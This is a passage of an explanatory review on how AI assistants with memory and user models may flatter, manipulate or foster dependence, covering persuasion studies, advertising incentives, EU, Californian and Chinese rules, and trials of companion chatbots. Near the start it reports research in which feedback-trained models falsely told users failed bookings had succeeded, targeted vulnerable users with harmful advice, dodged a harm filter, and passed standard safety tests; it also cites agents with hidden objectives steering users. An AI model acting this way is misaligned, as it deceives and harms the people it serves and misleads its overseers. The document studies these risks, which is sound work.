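In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on users' approval could produce something worse than the excessive agreement described so far. They repeatedly trained small open models, mainly an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models had already been through ordinary safety training and at first behaved well almost all the time.

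In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Honest reports of the error tended to get bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, some simulated users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful choices, and the model learned to write them.

Most real users would not reward that, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. Even when that share was only 2%, the model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and behaved harmfully towards them, but appropriately with everyone else. A user model could supply the same kind of cue. The dynamic-reward model described earlier explains why an objective might reward influence, and this experiment shows that a model can learn to earn that reward from a small minority of users.

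The remedies were only partly successful. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a second language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before training worked somewhat better. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. That is harder for a filter to catch, because a helpful assistant might mention the weather too.

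Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests showed no differences at all. A test that averages over ordinary users would miss behaviour that appears only with a few users.

These users were simulated, and the researchers gave some of them traits such as gullibility to make them easy to influence. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't increase the harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about plans that unfold over months. It is good evidence that approval can reward this behaviour and that a simple training method can produce it, but not that any deployed assistant has learned it.

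It is also unclear whether the models had intent. Their behaviour was systematic, since the same model gave different replies to near-identical users with different traits. When the researchers let one of the models write out its reasoning, it usually justified the harmful reply as good for the user. But this reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

Experiments with people have made parts of this picture more plausible. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and others, who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers are correct. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a later experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. The researchers gave the agents these objectives but did not tell them which tactics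 to use. Sabour's experiment shows that such steering can work, and Williams and colleagues show that training could produce it without anyone asking for it.

### How much personal data adds to persuasion

AI systems can be very persuasive without an obvious need for a detailed user model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text.

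Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they give. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished. The study didn't compare AI systems with and without personal data, so it can't show how much a user model would add.

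Two earlier studies looked at that more directly, with different results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents basic facts such as the participant's age and politics. In debates where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also led by Hackenburg, covered almost 77,000 people and 19 models, and found that persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and prompted a model than on personalisation.

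The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the 64.4% figure compares personalised AI with people and so mixes the benefit of personal data with whatever other advantages GPT-4 had. The larger study is better evidence about political persuasion across many models, and it suggests that the benefit of personal data is modest.

But these experiments mostly gave the persuader a few facts from a survey and one conversation. After eight months of conversations with Nadia, an assistant with notes would know about her father's heart disease, when she tends to give in and which arguments have failed before. It would also have hundreds of chances to raise a subject. Personal data may matter more under those conditions, but the three studies don't test this. For now, the evidence that memory makes models more persuasive is weaker than the evidence that it makes them agree with users.

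### Advertising and other commercial incentives

A company can create an incentive for manipulation without wanting users to be manipulated. Developers can collect user ratings for free, and training on them fits the commercial aim of keeping users satisfied and on the platform. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recommender system with a built-in incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictability helps keep them engaged.

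Advertising adds a third party whose interests can differ from the user's. Suppose an assistant rates running shoes from 0 to 10 by how well they suit Nadia, then adds a point for every dollar the seller pays. A pair rated 9 whose seller pays nothing ranks below a pair rated 7 whose seller pays 3 dollars. Nadia can discount the top-ranked pair if the assistant shows it as a labelled advertisement beside its own advice, but if the assistant uses the same score to write the advice, she can't tell that the payment changed the order.

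As noted earlier, Copilot's memories can already be used for advertising. People can turn this off, but only if they find the setting.

Personalised advertising is also hard for outsiders to police. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that courts often judge an advertisement by its effect on a typical reasonable person. That test works poorly when a company can aim a message at one person at a particular moment of the day. The company may also produce too many versions to monitor them all or recover them later.

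One remedy is to ask people how they want to be influenced. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, then use the answer as a target. This would be a helpful check on an assistant whose company earns money from users' attention, but the company would have a conflict of interest whenever users wanted to spend less time on the platform.

### The ban in the EU's AI Act

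Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique also does all of the following:

- It materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
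- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm threshold excludes most everyday cases. Nadia's mood-timed reminder and the shoe advertisement would almost certainly fall below it. A system that found users in financial trouble and covertly steered them into ruinous loans would be much more likely to meet it.

The word "purposefully" raises the problem of intent again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the final text, proposes to interpret it through incentives, intent and covertness, so that it covers systematic patterns but not chance events. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes several ways to attribute intention to a system, such as by its designers' aims or the product's purpose. It also considers relying on foreseeable harm, as negligence law does. In the final text, distorting behaviour can be the system's objective or merely its effect, so regulators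 don't have to prove that anyone intended it.

A foreseeability standard would suit systems like those Williams and colleagues trained. No developer told the systems to single out vulnerable users, but the experiment showed that training on raw user approval can lead to this behavior. A company that later trained an assistant the same way would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the risk.

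Harm from a long interaction can also build up gradually. *Manipulation and the AI Act* mentions years lost to mindless scrolling, where no single recommendation does significant damage. An assistant that agrees a little too readily every day could harm someone's health or career in a similar way. Because any one reply would reveal little, a regulator would probably need months of conversations, along with the notes the assistant held at each point, to show that the threshold had been met.

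## Dependence on an assistant that remembers

An assistant that agrees with Nadia too readily can do more harm if she has stopped asking anyone else. Whether she stops depends partly on how much she relies on the assistant and what she would lose by leaving it.

### Reliance, attachment and dependence

Reliance means letting a system do a task or acting on its advice. Attachment is an emotional bond with the system, which shows when a person misses it. Dependence is reliance that the person finds hard to reduce and that harms their skills, judgement or other relationships. This definition is stricter than Gabriel and colleagues' descriptions of emotional and material dependence, which require only that leaving the system would be painful or impractical.

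A switching cost is what a person loses by moving to another service or by giving up the service altogether. If a rival assistant would be better by $d$ points a week, and the user would lose $C$ points in lost notes and repeated explanations by switching, the user makes up the loss after $C/d$ weeks. With a gain of 2 points a week and a loss of 30, that takes 15 weeks. If another year of notes raises the loss to 100, it takes 50 weeks, so the user may stay with an assistant they no longer consider the best.

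Two questions help distinguish harmful reliance from useful reliance. The first is whether the person would struggle to cut back. The second is whether using the system has left them with less skill, poorer judgement or fewer people to turn to than they would otherwise have had. People who wear glasses would mostly answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and their reliance is not generally seen as harmful.

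Three invented users show how the test works. Helen is a manager whose assistant keeps her diary. Joe is blind, and his assistant reads his post and describes unfamiliar streets. Sam is a lonely 15-year-old who talks to his assistant for 40 minutes every night.

| | Would they struggle to cut back? | What has it cost them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | For a week or two | She remembers fewer appointments, which doesn't bother her | Reliance |
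| Joe | Yes, because he has few alternatives | Nothing, if he keeps up his other support | Reliance with a high switching cost |
| Sam | Yes, he sleeps badly without it | He has stopped replying to two friends | Probably dependence |

Joe's result could change if he gave up his mobility training because the assistant made it unnecessary. He would then be in the position of the visually impaired person in Gabriel and colleagues' example, who had no other help when the developer withdrew the feature. Sam's result depends on what his life was like before he installed the assistant. If his friendships had ended months earlier, he may have lost nothing by using it, and it may be the best company he has.

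### How a user model could deepen dependence

If Sam's assistant keeps notes about him, they could deepen his dependence in four steps:

1. The notes make its replies fit him better, so he uses it more.
2. He tells it more about himself, which improves the notes.
3. He brings it decisions that he would have made alone or discussed with a friend, and gets less practice at both.
4. Leaving would mean losing an assistant that knows him and going back to skills and friendships he has neglected.

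Two large randomised trials have tested parts of this by giving the assistant memory with some participants and not with others. For the first, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants could tell whether it remembered them, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it could read their earlier chats and 33.0 when it could not. Yet memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, or to their wellbeing. It did make them see the model as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (by 3 points out of 100) and as seeming more conscious (by 4.5).

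The second trial, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no personal information, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a questionnaire. Closeness grew in all three groups. It averaged 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without, with a margin of about a quarter of a point either way.

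The evidence for the second step is weaker but in the expected direction. People whose chatbot had memory didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. But the number of pieces of personal information in the messages rose by about 0.25 per session with memory, compared with 0.16 without. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the overall averages (3.34 with memory, 3.04 without) narrowly missed statistical significance.

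Memory could also make some people more guarded. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) asked people about a switch that turns a chatbot's memory on or off. Many valued continuity, and one said they felt heard because the chatbot knew their "backstory". But memory made people feel less protected, and some said they opened up because a chat would not last.

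On the third step, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to think of new uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. Some suggestions were impossible. People who had used the chatbot with memory accepted an average of about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the others, but no more impossible ones. Accepting a plausible suggestion can be good judgement, so this is not evidence of over-reliance. The groups also didn't differ in their confidence in their own abilities, though five days is very little time to lose the habit of deciding alone.

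The trial also had a flaw that makes small differences harder to interpret. After the first session, people in the memory group were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice than those in the group without personal information, even though the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The chatbot's instructions to personalise its replies probably caused this difference and could also explain some later ones.

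| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Better fit leads to more use | People notice memory but don't rate the assistant as more useful |
| More disclosure | Exploratory signs in one trial, with reasons to expect the opposite in some people |
| Less practice at deciding alone | Conjecture, with no sign of it after five days |
| Higher cost of leaving | Almost certain for practical tasks, but not measured |

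These null results are a reason to doubt that memory alone quickly makes people attached to an assistant. They apply less to Helen, whose assistant becomes hard to replace because it knows which clients cancel and when her children finish school. In the studies, the researchers chose the topics or the range of topics, and participants hadn't built up months of practical arrangements that they could lose.

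A richer memory could also have larger effects. In a four-week study of 60 people, *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared a stress-management chatbot that remembered conversations with one that also used data from a ring recording sleep, heart rate and activity. Participants praised the second chatbot's personalisation about three times as often (44.4% against 14.3%). Stress fell by 14.2% in that group and 3.6% in the other, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers did not assign people at random, and one recruitment flyer invited people to try the ring, so enthusiasm for the ring could explain some of the praise.

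### A month of daily conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers, from OpenAI and MIT, assigned participants to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, and to text or one of two kinds of voice. They found no significant effect of either assignment on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

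But the topic did affect whom participants wanted to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed answers from the same 981 people about whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues:

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
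| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Using the assistant helped create this preference for it. By the formal definition given earlier, the personal conversations influenced people relative to the non-personal ones. Most people would still choose a human, and they don't have to act on what they say in a survey, so this is not yet dependence.

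At the start, 31.6% of the personal group chose an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would rarely produce such a gap between groups of similar size. Dropouts might explain it, because 2,539 people enrolled and the researchers analysed fewer than 40% of them. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have left the personal group, and those who stayed may have been easier to win over. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, which helps correct for the gap at the start but not for a difference in how easily people were won over.

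Results from their shorter experiments point in the same direction, and fewer participants dropped out. After a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70.1% of people assigned to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. The human was a stranger, however, and fewer people would have chosen an AI over a friend.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for a pattern known from research on addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. They adjusted Llama's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, talked about itself and tried to build a relationship. At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points.

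Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Over the month, people who used a warmer version reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and at the end their desire to seek AI companionship in future was 6 points higher. Attachment was strongest with a version that was only moderately warm. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that version.

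They also grouped participants by how their liking and their sadness at parting changed over time. In 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person would show this pattern. For emotional conversations with a warm version, the figure was one in 11. But sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of these people may just have been sorry that the study was ending, which doesn't show that they would struggle to cut back.

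Using a warmer version of the assistant for four weeks neither improved nor worsened wellbeing. People who talked about their feelings ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, too small for most of them to notice.

### Advice that people like and return to

An assistant that agrees with people can keep them coming back even when its agreement does not help them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave people advice about conflicts with others from either a sycophantic model or one that was more willing to disagree. The sycophantic advice made people 28% less willing to repair the relationship in a hypothetical conflict and 10% less willing after a live chat. It also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Yet people trusted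 the sycophantic model more, rated its replies higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

These were single sessions, so they show why people might return but not whether they do. As the previous section explained, memory can make a model more sycophantic, which could strengthen the effect over time. No trial has yet studied memory and this effect together. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and others in which longer exposure to sycophantic AI made human company feel more effortful and less satisfying, which would fit the third and fourth steps above.

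Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used automated screening on 1.5 million real conversations with Claude to find ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude might, for example, confirm paranoid ideas or write a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and became more frequent over time. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion.

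A rate below one in a thousand can still mean thousands of conversations a day on a popular service. But the screening measured a potential for harm within a conversation, not what happened to the person afterwards. It would also miss someone who has asked Claude about every decision for months, if each conversation was reasonable on its own.

### Heavy use and the people who use AI heavily

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, regardless of the topic or voice they were given. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so it may not have caused those outcomes, although this is the result most often cited as evidence that chatbots harm heavy users. People may talk to a chatbot more because they are already lonely. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not fully solve this, because someone whose relationship ended in the second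 week could talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found the opposite association. During a week with a companion chatbot, loneliness fell more among people who sent more messages, although the result was only just statistically significant. This comparison has the same weakness, since people who were enjoying the chatbot may have written more. Together, the two results are a good reason not to judge the effect of heavy use by how much people choose to use a chatbot.

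Posts by enthusiasts are even harder to interpret. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in about 20% of posts by Character.AI users. People with strong feelings about a chatbot are more likely to write about it, so the share among ordinary users is probably much lower. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues chose participants to match the British population, and found that 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year and 4% did so daily. People who already used AI heavily were far more likely to use it this way.

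A trial could settle much of this by assigning people to different amounts of use, or by paying some heavy users to stop for a month. The second design would also directly measure how hard it is for them to cut back.

### Evidence of benefit

The trial that found less loneliness among people who sent more messages also reports that the companion chatbot reduced loneliness compared with a control group. Of the 406 people given the chatbot, 23% dropped out, compared with 14% of the 421 controls. This could exaggerate the benefit if the people who left were those the chatbot did not help. The researchers matched the remaining participants by demographics and reached the same conclusion.

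*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. This was a harder test because word games also give people something to do every day. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. This is evidence against the fear that a companion chatbot removes the desire for company, though people can also want company because they lack it.

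A chatbot can help someone without forming a lasting relationship with them. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they saw a breakup were less distressed afterwards. The improvement was still there a month later, though the control group had partly caught up by then. The session may therefore have helped mainly by speeding up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

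Benefits probably differ a lot between people. Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a human, then assigned them a partner regardless of their answer. People who wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a human did. Among those who wanted a human, the AI had no advantage on either measure. People who wanted the AI mostly expected it to judge them less.

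This matters for someone like Sam, who might tell an assistant things he would tell nobody else. Others can't get human help when they need it, because of cost, stigma or a shortage of therapists. For them, an assistant should often be compared with no support at all. One Character.AI user wrote that a chatbot "got me through a really dark time". But the main trials recruited adults, mostly from the general population, so they provide little evidence about lonely teenagers or people in crisis.

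### Measures against dependence

Developers first need to know who is affected. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. The 0.15% is far below the 23% in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' trial, mainly because a sign in a chat log has to be fairly explicit, whereas a slight rise in sadness over four weeks can count towards the 23%.

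ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions. None of the trials described here tested break reminders, but their results give a reason to expect little effect. The participants whose attachment grew were talking to a model for five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen a reminder that appears after an hour.

Shi and colleagues suggest that an assistant could notice emotional conversations and encourage the user to contact other people too. This addresses the harm to relationships more directly, but it is untested, and a user with nobody to call could take the suggestion as a rejection.

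Making the assistant less warm has better support. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' trial, people gradually came to like the colder versions more and found them as helpful as the warm ones. But when participants chose to say goodbye at the end, 15.8% of the coldest version's users felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

An abrupt change in an assistant's behaviour can hurt people who are already attached. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post from someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion chatbot over more than a year. An update then made it cooler and more distant, perhaps as a safety measure. The user knew it wasn't human but felt rejected and grieved for it. A gradual change with advance notice seems kinder, though nobody has compared the two.

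Portable memories reduce the practical difficulty of leaving, because a user can take stored notes to a competitor. This would help Helen a good deal, but it would help Sam less, because he may feel that the new assistant is a stranger even if it has his old one's notes. Portability also helps the new service start with a detailed user model, so it reduces dependence on one company more than dependence on assistants in general.

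A more ambitious approach is to reward a system for how well the person does without it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for people learning to race drones in a simulator. It mixes an expert program's steering with the learner's own and decides from moment to moment how much help to give. The learner wants to fly well now, but the coach's objective is

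$$V(s,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,q_0 + \gamma q_1 + \gamma^2 q_2 + \cdots\big] \quad \text{with no further help from the coach}$$

where $s$ is the current state of the race, $\theta$ is the learner's skill, $q_k$ scores the learner's flying $k$ steps from now and $\gamma$ gives later scores less weight. In other words, the coach scores well if the learner would fly well should it leave now. This differs from an assistance game, where both sides share one reward and the machine has no separate reason to step back.

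Calculating this during training takes a lot of computation, so the researchers instead rewarded the coach for each gain in a simulated learner's skill. In a study with 33 people, lap times fell by an average of 27.9% after 40 minutes of training with this coach, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% with two other methods.

An assistant built this way might ask the accountant what she thinks about resigning before it offers a view. Developers couldn't use lap times to measure how well she makes that decision alone, so they would need another measure. She would also have to want the practice. Joe wants his post read to him, and an assistant that made him try to read it himself would be useless to him. Companies that earn money from frequent use also have little reason to build a product that people come to need less.

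### What California and China require

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions, and it exempts bots used only for customer service. Operators have to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
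- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuous use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from those minors
- report each year on crisis referrals, starting in July 2027.

People harmed by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026 and address dependence more directly. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to create dependence or replace social contact. It required them to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction, and suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use. They also had to offer an easy way to leave and get a guardian's consent before providing emotional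 companionship to a minor. The final text may differ in some of these details.

At 40 minutes a night, Sam would not reach either time limit. A duty to detect dependence could cover him, but only if the provider analysed his conversations for signs of emotional distress, and a wrong guess could deprive him of a source of support. The trials are little help in setting a threshold, because they measured attachment in adults over a few weeks, not whether a teenager had stopped replying to his friends.
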